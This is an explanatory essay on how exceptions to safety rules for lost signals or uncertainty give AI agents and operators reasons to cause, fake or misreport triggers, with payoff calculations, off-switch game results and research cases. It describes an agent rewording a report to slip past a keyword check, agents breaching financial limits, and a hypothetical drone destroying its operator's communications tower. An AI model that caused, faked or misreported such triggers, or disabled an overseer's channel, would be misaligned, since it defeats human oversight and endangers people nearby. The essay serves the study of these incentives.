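# How exceptions to safety rules for uncertain or degraded conditions change the behaviour of AI systems and their operators

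## What an exception for uncertain or degraded conditions is

An exception for uncertain or degraded conditions is a clause that lets a person or AI system depart from a safety rule while equipment, information or supervision works less well than the rule assumes. The condition is the trigger, and the fallback is what the person or system may do while the trigger lasts. For example, a pilot in cloud flies on instructions from the ground but may continue without them if the radio fails. An AI system may have to ask before it deletes a file, unless the user is away. Most such clauses are sensible, but they give anyone who would like to do what the fallback allows a reason to want the trigger. That person or system may be able to cause the trigger, fake it, prolong it or see it where it doesn't exist.

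A hypothetical warehouse robot carries goods through a building. Before it enters an aisle it shares with people, it must wait for clearance from a person, who sends "wait" or "clear" from a handset. The one exception is that the robot may enter slowly if the clearance signal has been lost for 60 seconds. The trigger is the 60 seconds without a signal, and the fallback is the slow entry. The person with the handset is the overseer, someone who can approve, correct or stop what the system does. The operator is the company that runs the robot and answers for its use.

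### Why rules have exceptions

Without the exception, a flat battery in the handset leaves the robot standing at the mouth of the aisle until somebody notices. In a warehouse this is usually a nuisance, but it is worse if the robot is blocking a fire exit. Without an exception, the same rule would not work for an aircraft, which cannot stop in the air and wait for its radio to recover.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a procedure for one such degraded condition, the loss of two-way radio by a pilot flying under instrument rules. The FAA's *Section 4. Two-way Radio Communications Failure* says that if the weather is good enough to fly by sight, the pilot continues by sight and lands as soon as practicable. Otherwise, the pilot continues by fixed steps, which begin with the route that controllers last assigned. Controllers manage traffic on the assumption that the pilot is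 doing this, so the fallback keeps the aircraft both moving and predictable to people who can no longer talk to it. US regulations also contain a much looser exception. As the FAA notes, a pilot may deviate from any of the general operating rules in two whole subparts "to the extent required to meet an emergency". This limits how far the pilot may deviate, but there is no list of what counts as an emergency.

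Some exceptions are unwritten. In *Are there any Rules?*, Endicott (2001) considers the English rule that cars must stop at red lights, and imagines a driver who runs one to rush a dying passenger to hospital or to make way for an ambulance. Even if no lawmaker had written an exemption, he would expect a law-abiding magistrate to find that the driver had not broken the law. The rules of chess don't allow such exceptions, so a player may not move a bishop sideways however desperate the position. Chess can have rules this strict because the worst they can force on anyone is a lost game.

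### When uncertainty permits more, and when it permits less

Under the warehouse robot's exception, uncertainty permits more. When the signal is gone, the robot may do something that a "wait" message would have forbidden. Many rules work the other way. In VDA 5050, an interface that lets a single control system run warehouse robots from different makers, uncertainty permits less or changes nothing. The German car industry's association publishes the interface, and announced version 3.0 in April 2026 (VDA, 2026). The specification includes "release" zones, for which a robot needs permission. Losing that permission is a critical error, and the robot must not continue driving. The error stands until the robot is out of the zone or has its permission back. A robot that has lost track of its position has a fatal error, and can neither drive nor take new orders until a person steps in. A dirty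 laser scanner is only a warning, and the robot carries on as before.

Whether it is safer to stop or continue depends mostly on whether doing nothing is safe. A robot can stand still at little risk and an aircraft can't, so it makes sense that the pilot keeps going under the aviation rule and the machine stops under the robot standard. Remote control by a person is an option in between. Wagner, Toenning and colleagues, in *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050*, describe it as a practical fallback for the rare cases that a robot cannot handle alone, and they propose an extension to the VDA 5050 standard, which has no built-in provision for it. Remote control keeps the goods moving with a human still making the decisions, but it needs a working link, which is missing in the aisle example.

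The direction of the exception changes what people have reason to do. Someone who wants the delivery finished has a reason to overlook a lost signal if the loss stops the robot, and a reason to find one if the loss lets the robot in. Even in the second case, losing the signal lets the robot do more only when the overseer's answer would have been "wait" or would have been slow to come. If the overseer would have sent "clear", the robot could have gone in at normal speed, so losing the signal delays it. How much the robot gains from the exception depends on its payoffs.

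### AI agents and reinforcement learning

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps to complete a task. Most current agents have a large language model at the centre, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to produce the next piece of text. Software around the model turns some of its output into actions, such as running a command, opening a file or sending an email, and then feeds the result back to the model as more text, from which the model produces its next action. The loop continues until the model declares the task finished or someone stops it. An agent has no view of the world beyond its training, its instructions and what its tools return, so a tool that fails, or a question that the user doesn't answer, puts it in degraded conditions in the most ordinary way. The operator, meanwhile, often learns what happened from the agent's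 own account. The party that gains from an exception can therefore also be the party that reports on the trigger. ("Gains" means only that the exception helps the agent finish its task or earn a higher score. It implies nothing about what the agent wants.)

Reinforcement learning is training in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more frequent. The system attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and training adjusts the system's parameters, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour. In the simplest version, the adjustment after one attempt is

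Δθ = α (R − b) Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ is the parameters, πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the system takes action aₜ in situation sₜ, R is the score of the attempt, b is the average score so far, and α sets the step size. The sum runs over every action in the attempt. When an attempt scores above the average, the update raises the probability of all its actions, including any that had nothing to do with the success.

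Suppose a developer trains the warehouse robot on deliveries per hour. In some attempts the robot happens to wait behind a steel rack, which blocks the radio. The signal drops, and after 60 seconds the robot goes in. If those attempts score better than the ones in which it waited for a busy person to answer, training makes it wait behind the rack more often. The score doesn't depend on why the signal was lost. A developer who foresaw the problem could subtract points for it, but the habit can form without anyone intending it.

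### Five ways a trigger can come to hold

In the warehouse, the robot can end up treating the 60 seconds as having passed in any of these ways:

1. The trigger arises by itself. The handset's battery dies, or a forklift parks in the path of the signal.
2. Somebody causes it. The robot switches off its receiver or drives behind the steel rack. The operator can do it too, by moving the transmitter to a corner with bad reception.
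3. Somebody leaves it unrepaired. The signal drops on its own, and the robot could recover it by reversing two metres but stays put. Or the maintenance team knows about a dead spot and never gets round to it.
4. Somebody reports it falsely. The signal was there all along, and the robot's log records a loss.
5. Somebody reads the situation so that it seems to hold. The link works, but the overseer has put the handset down to lift a box, and the robot treats 60 seconds without an answer as 60 seconds without a signal.

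If the party that benefits from the exception either caused the loss or left it unrepaired, the result is a self-caused trigger.

Only lying about a signal requires intent, because the liar must know the signal was there. A faulty receiver can report losses that never happened without anyone lying. People can cause a loss deliberately, but the robot that learned to wait behind the rack causes it without any plan. Neglect can happen without anyone thinking about the exception at all. If a maintenance team has forty faults to fix and one of them speeds up deliveries, the team will probably fix that one last. People also often read the trigger into a situation sincerely, through motivated reasoning. They reason towards a conclusion they already favour, and to them it feels like ordinary thinking.

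Verification, a check by someone other than the beneficiary that the trigger really held, catches some of these cases and misses others. In the VDA interface, robots report their own errors, but the message broker, the server that passes messages between the robots and the control system, reports broken connections. Each robot leaves a broken-connection notice with the broker when it connects, and the broker publishes the notice if the link stops unexpectedly. A robot that disconnects normally sends a different message first. The absence of the broker's notice would therefore expose a robot that claimed a lost connection while its link was up. The check would not catch a robot that had driven behind the rack, because that link really did break, and the notice is the same whether a forklift or the robot itself caused the break.

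The list leaves out robots that go beyond what the exception allows without tampering with the trigger, such as one that enters at full speed after a real loss, or enters after 20 seconds. Three claims need separate evidence: that AI agents exceed their limits when conditions fail, that they misreport conditions, and that they cause the conditions.

### Whether the exception is part of the rule

People can read a trigger into a situation only where the wording leaves room, so one response is to write the rule out in full. In *The Real Rules Have No Exceptions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Said Achmiz (2019) argues that the stated rule was never the whole rule. Achmiz borrows the example of someone who has sworn off cookies and then comes across what are supposedly the best cookies in the state. If that person eats them and calls it a legitimate exception, the real rule was the ban on cookies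 plus whatever criteria made this occasion legitimate. Achmiz advises replacing a rule as soon as a real exception turns up with a new one that covers it, while keeping the rules simple and checking now and then that the criteria haven't become looser.

On this view, the robot's full rule is "wait for clearance, or for 60 seconds without a signal, and in the second case go slowly". The exception is then plainly a second way into the aisle, and anyone assessing the rule has to ask how often the robot will take it and who controls whether it is open. This part of the argument seems right.

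Finkelstein (2000), in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, discusses two legal philosophers with similar views. Ronald Dworkin held that an accurate statement of a rule would include its exceptions, and Frederick Schauer held that adding an exception to a rule is no different from changing it. She objects that both views leave no room for exceptions, since recognising an exception leaves the rule unchanged. Her example is a door sign that reads "Do not enter unless authorized personnel". The rule itself covers authorised staff. A doctor who goes in because someone behind the door is having a heart attack is a true exception, because that reason for entering lies outside the rule. By her usage, the robot's 60-second clause is not an exception, because it is written into the rule. The broader definition used for the robot covers both kinds, but her distinction is useful because it separates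 triggers fixed in advance from triggers that somebody has to recognise on the spot.

The exceptions to a rule often can't all be written out. Holton (2009), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, starts from a remark by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who held that a promise to visit a friend gives way when someone is dangerously ill. Hart thought that such exceptions are "incapable of exhaustive statement" and that a rule ending in "unless" is still a rule. Holton sees a dilemma in how to finish the "unless", because a complete list of exceptions is impossible if Hart is right, and an open-ended clause such as "unless there is reason not to" is trivial.

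Holton adds a condition to every rule, which he calls "That's it". The condition is that there are no further relevant facts and rules that supersede this one. One rule supersedes another when its conditions include all of the other's and at least one more, and its verdict is incompatible with the other's. For the robot, the first rule might be that it must wait if it has no clearance. A second rule supersedes the first by letting the robot enter slowly if it has no clearance and the signal has been lost for 60 seconds. A third supersedes the second by requiring the robot to wait if, in addition, its camera shows somebody kneeling in the aisle. Nobody can write down the whole series, but each rule binds when its conditions are met and nothing further applies. This is a good answer to the worry that unlistable exceptions leave no rule at all. However, somebody has to judge each time that nothing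 further applies, and the robot has to make that judgment when it is in the aisle with the signal down.

Achmiz's position can accommodate this, but the real rule then becomes the written text plus someone's judgment. That is less informative than a list, though it does show whose judgment it is. Whose judgment it is can decide a case, as it did in *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 decision of the New York Court of Appeals that Endicott discusses. Frank Palmer had left his farm to his grandson Elmer in his will. Elmer, afraid that Frank would change it, poisoned him and then claimed the farm. A will takes effect on a death, so Elmer had caused the trigger himself, but it was still real. The court rejected his claim, although the will was valid.

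## When triggering an exception pays

Whether it pays the warehouse robot to lose its signal depends on a few quantities. Let R be the payoff under the rule and E the payoff under the exception. A payoff can be a score for a system in training or money for its operator. For the robot it is deliveries per hour, so R is what it manages while it has to wait for clearance, and E is what it manages while the signal is down and it may enter slowly. (In the training formula, R stood for the score of one attempt. From here on it is the payoff under the rule.)

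Let p be the chance that the trigger arises by itself. If the robot leaves the signal alone, its expected payoff is

(1 − p)R + pE = R + p(E − R)

Now suppose that it interferes, for example by taking a route with bad reception, and so raises the chance of the trigger to q. Interfering costs c, whether or not the signal then drops. With chance d somebody finds out and imposes a penalty F. The expected payoff becomes

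R + q(E − R) − c − dF

Interference pays when the second expression is larger than the first. The R on each side cancels, which leaves

(q − p)(E − R) > c + dF

The left side is the extra time under the exception, multiplied by how much better the exception is than the rule. The right side is what the system gives up to get that time. If E equals R, the left side is zero and no amount of extra time is worth giving anything up for. The left side is also small if p is close to 1. For example, a robot in a building with almost no radio coverage gains little from a detour to lose the signal.

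### The robot's numbers

Suppose the overseer is busy and slow to answer. The robot makes 10 deliveries an hour under the rule and 14 under the exception. On its ordinary route the signal is down 2% of the time, so p is 0.02. Another route runs behind the steel racks, where the signal is down 42% of the time, so q is 0.42. That route is longer, and the extra distance alone reduces output by 0.6 deliveries an hour.

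The detour gains 0.40 × 4 = 1.6 deliveries an hour and loses 0.6, so it is worthwhile. If the company checks some of the routes, with a 0.3 chance of catching the detour and a penalty worth 4 deliveries, the loss rises to 0.6 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.8 and the detour is no longer worthwhile. If the exception allows only 11 deliveries an hour, the gain falls to 0.4 and the detour isn't worthwhile even without a penalty.

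| Case | Ordinary route | Route behind the racks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 14, no penalty | 10.08 | 11.08 | +1.00 |
| E = 14, d = 0.3, F = 4 | 10.08 | 9.88 | −0.20 |
| E = 11, no penalty | 10.02 | 9.82 | −0.20 |

Reinforcement learning leads to the same behaviour without any person or system working out the inequality. Suppose each attempt lasts an hour and, early in training, the robot goes behind the racks in one attempt out of ten. Without a penalty, its average score is 10.18. Attempts behind the racks score 0.90 above that average, so each update tends to make the route more likely, and the robot drifts towards it without planning to evade anybody. With the penalty, those attempts score 0.18 below the new average, so training tends to make the route less likely, but the effect is about five times weaker. If scores in the warehouse are noisy, the effect could take a long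 time to show.

The penalty also has to be in the score the robot is trained on. If an inspector fines the company but the company keeps training the robot on deliveries, F is 4 for the company and 0 for the robot, and the robot still drifts behind the racks.

The same inequality applies to the other ways a trigger can come to hold, but with different numbers. A false log entry takes almost no time to write and can keep the exception in force permanently, so q is 1 and the gain is 0.98 × 4 = 3.92. At a 0.3 chance of discovery, F would have to be above 13 deliveries to deter this, far more than was enough to stop the detour. When the signal drops by itself and nobody restores it, c is negative, because staying put saves the time needed to reverse two metres and recover the link. When a robot treats an unanswered call as a lost signal, c is zero and d is probably small, since the log can accurately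 record the 60 seconds of silence. Economics has a theory of how often somebody should check and how large the penalty should be.

Some evidence suggests that a target alone can push AI agents past their limits. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) compares eight language models acting as agents in simulated economic settings. When neither the user nor any simulated counterpart asked for a violation, the models still broke their limits in 10.1% to 29.5% of cases. In one setting, every model refused an outright request to breach a cap, but several breached it when they had only a target for returns to pursue. Overall, though, six of the eight models committed more violations when the user asked for them. These agents had no exception to trigger, so the result doesn't show whether agents would cause a trigger. It does suggest that E − R can matter for a system whose only stake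 is the task in its instructions.

### Moral hazard

Economists have long studied a version of this problem as moral hazard, the incentive to take on more risk when somebody else bears part of the cost. The standard example is insurance. The owner of a warehouse with £100,000 of stock and full fire cover has less reason to pay for sprinklers. If the policy pays £140,000, the owner profits when the building burns down.

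The robot's exception resembles the second policy. When the signal is lost, the exception lets the robot make 14 deliveries an hour instead of none, but it makes only 10 an hour when the signal works. Lowering E to 10 would remove the reason to break the link, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to repair it. Insurers often leave part of the loss with the customer, so the customer still has a reason to buy sprinklers.

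The people working in the warehouse aisle bear the risk, but the robot's payoff doesn't include it. Suppose that each hour under the exception does them harm, through danger and disruption, equivalent to losing 3 deliveries. At the natural rate of 2%, the exception is still worth having, because each of those hours allows 14 deliveries when there would otherwise be none. The detour adds 0.40 hours under the exception for every hour worked, which raises the robot's score by 1.0 but harms the people in the aisle by the equivalent of 1.2 deliveries. The combined result is a loss of 0.2, though a company that looks only at deliveries sees an improvement.

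Moral hazard is hard to deal with when the party that bears the consequences cannot see what the other party does. Economists treat this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another but knows more and has different interests. The operator sees the deliveries and the list of lost connections, but unless it also compares routes, it can't see that the robot went looking for bad reception. The chance of detection, d, is then zero, and a penalty has no effect.

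The economic vocabulary fits people better than it fits the robot. An insured owner weighs the price of sprinklers against the premium, and may hold back from arson because of conscience or fear of prison, both of which belong in c or F. A trained system has only the penalties its score gives it, so if nothing in the score reflects the danger in the aisle, training does not discourage it.

### Which variables an agent has a reason to control

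To use the inequality, somebody must already have noticed that the signal matters. A real system has hundreds of variables, and its designers need a way to find the ones that an agent could gain by influencing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a test that needs only a causal influence diagram, which is a drawing of what affects what. The diagram has one kind of node for the agent's decision, another for its payoff (the "utility") and a third for everything else. Arrows run from causes to effects, never form a loop and never start at the payoff.

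In the robot's diagram, the decision is the route and the payoff is deliveries. Arrows run from the route to the signal, from the signal to whether the exception is in force, and from there to deliveries. A second path runs from the route to deliveries through the distance travelled. Flat batteries and parked forklifts also have arrows into the signal, and the overseer's workload has one into how long the robot waits.

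Everitt and colleagues say that there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

𝔼[U(X_d)] ≠ 𝔼[U]

Here U is the payoff, and X_d is the value that X would take if the agent made some decision d. The left side is the payoff if X behaved as it would under d while everything else stayed as it is. This isolates the decision's effect through X alone. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the payoff. In the robot's diagram, the signal lies on such a path, and so does whether the exception is in force. The forklifts do not, because no arrow leads from the route to them. The robot would benefit if forklifts blocked the signal more often, but it can't make that happen.

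In the case with the penalty, the best route is the ordinary one, which yields 10.08. If the robot kept to that route but the signal behaved as it does behind the racks, the yield would be 10 + 0.42 × 4 = 11.68. The difference of 1.6 is the left side of the inequality, and because it is positive, the robot has an incentive to control the signal under the definition. With E at 11, the difference is 0.4, so the incentive remains, but it is smaller than the loss from taking the detour.

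The test therefore identifies incentives without showing which ones are worth acting on. Everitt and colleagues write that their results do not help to compare the strength of incentives. The test also depends on the diagram being right. A designer who didn't know that the racks block the radio would leave out the arrow from route to signal and wrongly conclude that there was no incentive. The test is most useful for ruling variables out, because a variable with no path through it needs no further attention.

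Their own example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system has an incentive to change opinions, for instance with posts that stir up strong emotions and make the user more predictable. They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions then brings no reward, provided that the model correctly predicts what the user would have clicked with their original opinions. The equivalent for an exception would be a reward that doesn't depend on the trigger. A company can also stop the AI system from influencing the trigger by having its central control system choose the routes.

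Similar diagrams also bear on whether an agent intends the trigger. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention so that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome is instrumental in achieving its utility. The test in the diagram is the same as for an instrumental control incentive. If there is no path from the agent's decision to a variable, the agent cannot influence that variable, "intentionally or otherwise". If the central system picks the routes, a robot that ends up in a dead spot hasn't caused the lost signal by its choice of route, even if the loss raises its score.

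### When uncertainty means stopping

Many rules make the machine stop when something is unclear, as the VDA interface does when a robot loses track of its position. E is then lower than R, and usually zero. The inequality still applies, but its left side is positive only if q is smaller than p, so the gain comes from making the trigger rarer.

Suppose the robot must stop whenever its position check fails, which happens 10% of the time, and otherwise makes 10 deliveries an hour. Cleaning the scanner would reduce failures to 2%, a gain of (0.02 − 0.10) × (0 − 10) = 0.8 deliveries an hour. If the effort of cleaning is equivalent to losing 0.5 deliveries an hour, it is worth doing, so the stopping rule usefully gives the operator a reason to maintain the equipment. But someone could get the same gain with no effort by loosening the threshold at which the software reports a failure. Loosening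 the threshold is therefore more rewarding than cleaning unless the expected penalty dF is equivalent to losing more than 0.5 deliveries an hour.

Checking less often takes even less effort. A robot that checks its position once an hour finds fewer problems than one that checks every minute and saves the time the checks take, so c is negative. The only part of the payoff that could discourage this is the loss from collisions, if the score counts them and they happen often enough to affect training.

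*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that removed terms from a report because they would have stopped its work. GLM-5.1, a Chinese language model, had the job of flagging legal risks in data-processing contracts. A script further down the line rejected any report that contained terms such as "GDPR" (the EU's data protection law), "penalties" or "high risk". This clearly conflicted with the agent's job, but instead of raising the conflict, the agent reworded the report so that it would pass. Its closing message described the report as "carefully worded to avoid forbidden keywords", so it is hard to say that it deceived the user. The script was the only safeguard the agent got around, and it was badly designed, since it rejected reports for flagging the risks they were meant to flag. Still, a check that halts the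 work when certain words appear gives an agent a reason to avoid those words.

The same work also reports that prompts that dwell on performance measures can leave an agent so focused on the metric that it never retrieves the safety norms that apply. The benchmark's explanation, that the agent narrows its attention, is an interpretation of how agents behaved and could be wrong in particular cases. This doesn't affect the inequality, because an agent that doesn't look up the rule never learns that it should have stopped.

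The sign of E − R determines which logs should worry an overseer. If the exception lets the robot in, the overseer should suspect a log with too many lost signals, and if uncertainty stops the robot, a log with hardly any reports of uncertainty. Both kinds of rule can apply to one robot. If it may enter when the signal fails but must stop when its position check fails, it has an incentive to over-report signal failures and under-report failed position checks.

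A design can try to make the agent itself avoid uncertain situations. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an idealised agent with an optimising policy, which pursues reward, and mentor policies, which take over when a safety trigger holds. The agent weighs many models of its environment to estimate the best value it can still attain, and the trigger holds when this estimate falls to −1 or lower. Strange situations lower the estimate, because the agent then gives more weight to models in which past data no longer count and rewards may be negative.

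The paper proves that the optimising policy never acts once a certain measure of strangeness reaches a threshold. When the policy does act, it always picks an action that keeps the measure below that threshold. Interfering unusually with the surroundings would therefore make this agent lose its control, the opposite of what happens to the robot behind the racks. Rewording a report wouldn't help the agent either, since the trigger depends on its own estimate. But the trigger is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether it holds. Any working version would need an approximation, and the proof wouldn't automatically apply to it.

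### The drone and the communications tower

The best-known story of a machine causing its own trigger comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* recounts it. In the story, a simulated drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human gave the final go or no-go. When the operator sometimes refused permission, the drone killed the operator. After the trainers took away points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to hold it back.

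The simulation never happened. On 2 June the society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton still said "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" to see that the outcome was plausible. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) could not establish where outside the military the thought experiment came from. The story is therefore not evidence of what drones do, but it can still be a sound argument if its assumptions are reasonable.

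The drone scenario makes several assumptions. The drone gets points for destroying sites and none for obeying the operator's refusal. The penalty covers killing the operator but not destroying the tower, so the trainers have penalised one method and left E − R unchanged. Nothing physically prevents the drone from firing at its own side, and The War Zone asked why the designers would rely on lost points when they could have used a geofence, a boundary that the system cannot cross. The simulation would also have to include a tower that the drone can destroy and that carries the operator's messages. Otherwise, hitting the tower in training would not change the drone's score.

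The story works only if the drone obeys every refusal it hears and treats silence as permission. Suppose there are ten sites worth one point each, and the operator would approve six, so R is 6. If the drone may attack whenever it hears no refusal, destroying the tower raises E to 10, and the drone gains 4 points before accounting for the missile it uses. If it needs a "yes" for every attack, destroying the tower reduces E to 0, so it would lose 6 points and has reason to protect the tower. A drone that could ignore refusals would have no reason to destroy the tower, because it could attack all ten sites anyway. The path test doesn't distinguish these drones very well, because the tower lies on a path to the payoff whether the drone gains by destroying it or by protecting it.

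By contrast, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), in force since January of that year, requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to end it or get further input from its operator. The 2012 version it replaced addressed lost communications directly, barring semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets by themselves once the link had failed.

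Armed forces do have reasons to want the opposite. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are becoming critical because the US military is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. A drone that returns home whenever the enemy jams its radio would be of little use there. A July 2026 article in Just Security, written while an update of the directive was pending, pointed out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. For such a weapon, a policy change could raise E from 0 to 10 without any hardware changes.

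## Exceptions that depend on what the overseer or the system knows

The drone in Hamilton's story destroyed a tower to stop an answer from arriving. An exception is easier to trigger when its condition is a gap in somebody's knowledge. A company might let its warehouse robot enter an aisle without clearance when the overseer can't see the aisle well enough to judge, or let it use its best guess when its instructions are unclear. The robot could then trigger the first exception by leaving a detail out of a report, and the second by not asking a question. Neither omission takes much effort or shows up in a log the way a detour does. Whether the robot gains from this depends on how much the overseer's answer is worth to it.

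### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that a person can switch off but that can also disable the switch. The robot moves first. It can act at once without giving the person a say, announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot tries to maximise the person's payoff but has only a probability distribution over U. The person knows U and, if rational, allows the action whenever U is at least 0.

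Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that the aisle is empty and the goods are urgent, in which case entering is worth 10, and a 0.3 chance that somebody is working there, in which case entering is worth −20.

| Robot's choice | Aisle empty (0.7) | Somebody there (0.3) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and wait | 10 | 0 | 7 |

The robot should enter if it has to decide alone. Waiting for the overseer is better than entering by 6, because the overseer blocks the cases that would result in a loss of 20 and allows the others.

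The general result needs one line of mathematics. Whatever U turns out to be, the larger of U and 0 is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same is therefore true of the averages:

𝔼[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(𝔼[U], 0)

The left side is the payoff from waiting for a rational overseer, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns nonzero probability to both positive and negative values of U. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, although the gain is then smaller.

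If an exception lets this robot in when the signal fails, losing the signal still lowers its payoff by 6, because E is 1 and R is 7 in the payoff condition from the previous section. The robot therefore has an incentive to keep the radio working.

### What the result assumes

The off-switch result requires the robot and the overseer to have the same payoff. For the warehouse robot trained on deliveries per hour, the overseer's order to wait only reduces the number of deliveries it can make.

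The overseer's decision also has to depend on U. If the overseer approved 70% of requests at random, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, which is less than entering at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such an overseer to lightning, which can also switch off a robot but is unrelated to whether the robot was doing something harmful.

Real overseers are somewhere in between. Suppose the overseer gives the wrong answer in a fraction e of cases. Waiting is then worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, which is better than entering at once if e is below about 46%. But if the robot is 95% sure that the aisle is empty, waiting is worth 9.5(1 − e) − e and entering at once is worth 8.5, so waiting is better only if e is below about 9.5%. The more confident the robot is, the more accurate the overseer must be for waiting to be the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving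 car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

They also derive a formula for a robot whose uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² 𝔼[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the chance that the overseer lets an action of value U go ahead, and π′ is its slope, which measures how strongly the decision responds to the value. C is the event that the overseer overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is the value that would be lost to overrides if they happened at random. Waiting is better when the robot is unsure enough, and the overseer discerning enough, that the first term exceeds the second.

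In effect, a robot that reasons this way has an unwritten exception that lets it bypass the overseer when the overseer is too unreliable given the robot's level of confidence. The robot makes both of the estimates being compared, so an overconfident robot will find that the exception applies without anyone else having done anything.

Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because an underconfident robot is easy to correct but not very useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and less when they added more uncertainty. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

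Later work has mostly described these limits in more detail. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though the result doesn't show that uncertainty is enough. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others, as reported in *The Veto Variable* (2026), found that an agent with a good model of an imperfect person's preferences can serve that person better than an obedient one. The same paper mentions Thornley's proposal to build agents with no preference between longer and shorter runs, an approach that would not rely on uncertainty about goals.

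*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the setting to many steps. At each step, an AI system either acts or asks. Its incentive to ask comes from the rewards it learns from, not from built-in uncertainty about what the person wants. This is closer to how developers train current agents, but the system's deference is only as good as those rewards.

The original game also assumes that asking doesn't reduce the robot's utility. If asking reduced it by more than 6, the robot in the example would enter without asking. The game further assumes that the overseer is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that with other sources, a robot might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide. A robot whose camera could show it whether the aisle was empty would get the full 7 without the overseer, and would avoid any loss from asking.

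### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game the person knows everything that matters, but an assistant that has just read through a company's code will often know things its user doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the assumptions that both sides share a payoff and that the person is rational, but lets each side see only part of the situation.

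In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal chances, and only the user knows which. The assistant has obtained code for the job from another agent. The code works on only one of the two versions, again with equal chances, and only the assistant knows which. These are the payoffs if the code runs:

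| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (harmless failure) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for approval. A user on version 1.0 expects a payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses, while a user on version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and approves. The average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Suppose the assistant runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the 2.0 code. The 1.0 code yields 3 or −1. The 2.0 code yields 5 when the user approves it on version 2.0 and 0 when the user refuses it on version 1.0. The average is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4. This is the highest average the pair can get without talking to each other, so an assistant that serves a perfectly rational user will sometimes bypass that user.

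Asking every time goes wrong because a user on version 1.0 has to refuse every request, including the ones that would have worked. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, asking every time would yield 2, more than either plan. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make all the decisions without loss. The assistant can therefore always ask when the user knows everything it knows, and never needs to ask when it knows everything the user knows.

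It would seem to follow that informing the user better makes the assistant wait more. In a variant of the example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Computer runs 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask every time and for the user to approve only on 2.0, which yields 6/6 = 1. If the user sees the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run code A without asking and to ask only about code B, which yields 8/6. Asking every time would still yield 7/6 with this user, so the extra information helps even if the assistant keeps asking every time, but it helps more if the assistant runs code A without asking.

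Making the assistant less informed can also reduce how often it asks. Letting it send messages can have the same effect, unless it can send enough of them to share everything it has seen. In one construction, allowing a single extra message changes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting.

None of this gives the assistant a reason to keep the user uninformed. When the two share a payoff and play optimally, giving either one more information never lowers that payoff. The user's lack of information can make it right for the assistant to bypass them, but the assistant would still prefer an informed user.

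This changes if the user reads a request for approval without considering why the assistant asked. Garber and colleagues show that giving such a user better information can lower the payoff, so an assistant could have a reason to choose the less informative view for the user and thereby cause the condition that triggers the exception. They cite experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand tended to reason in roughly this limited way.

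Garber and colleagues argue that plans with the best payoff for the user can still be a problem, because the payoff function may leave out part of what people want, which could include being consulted. They leave open how often cases like theirs come up in practice. Their examples involve a single decision, and asking does not reduce the payoff.

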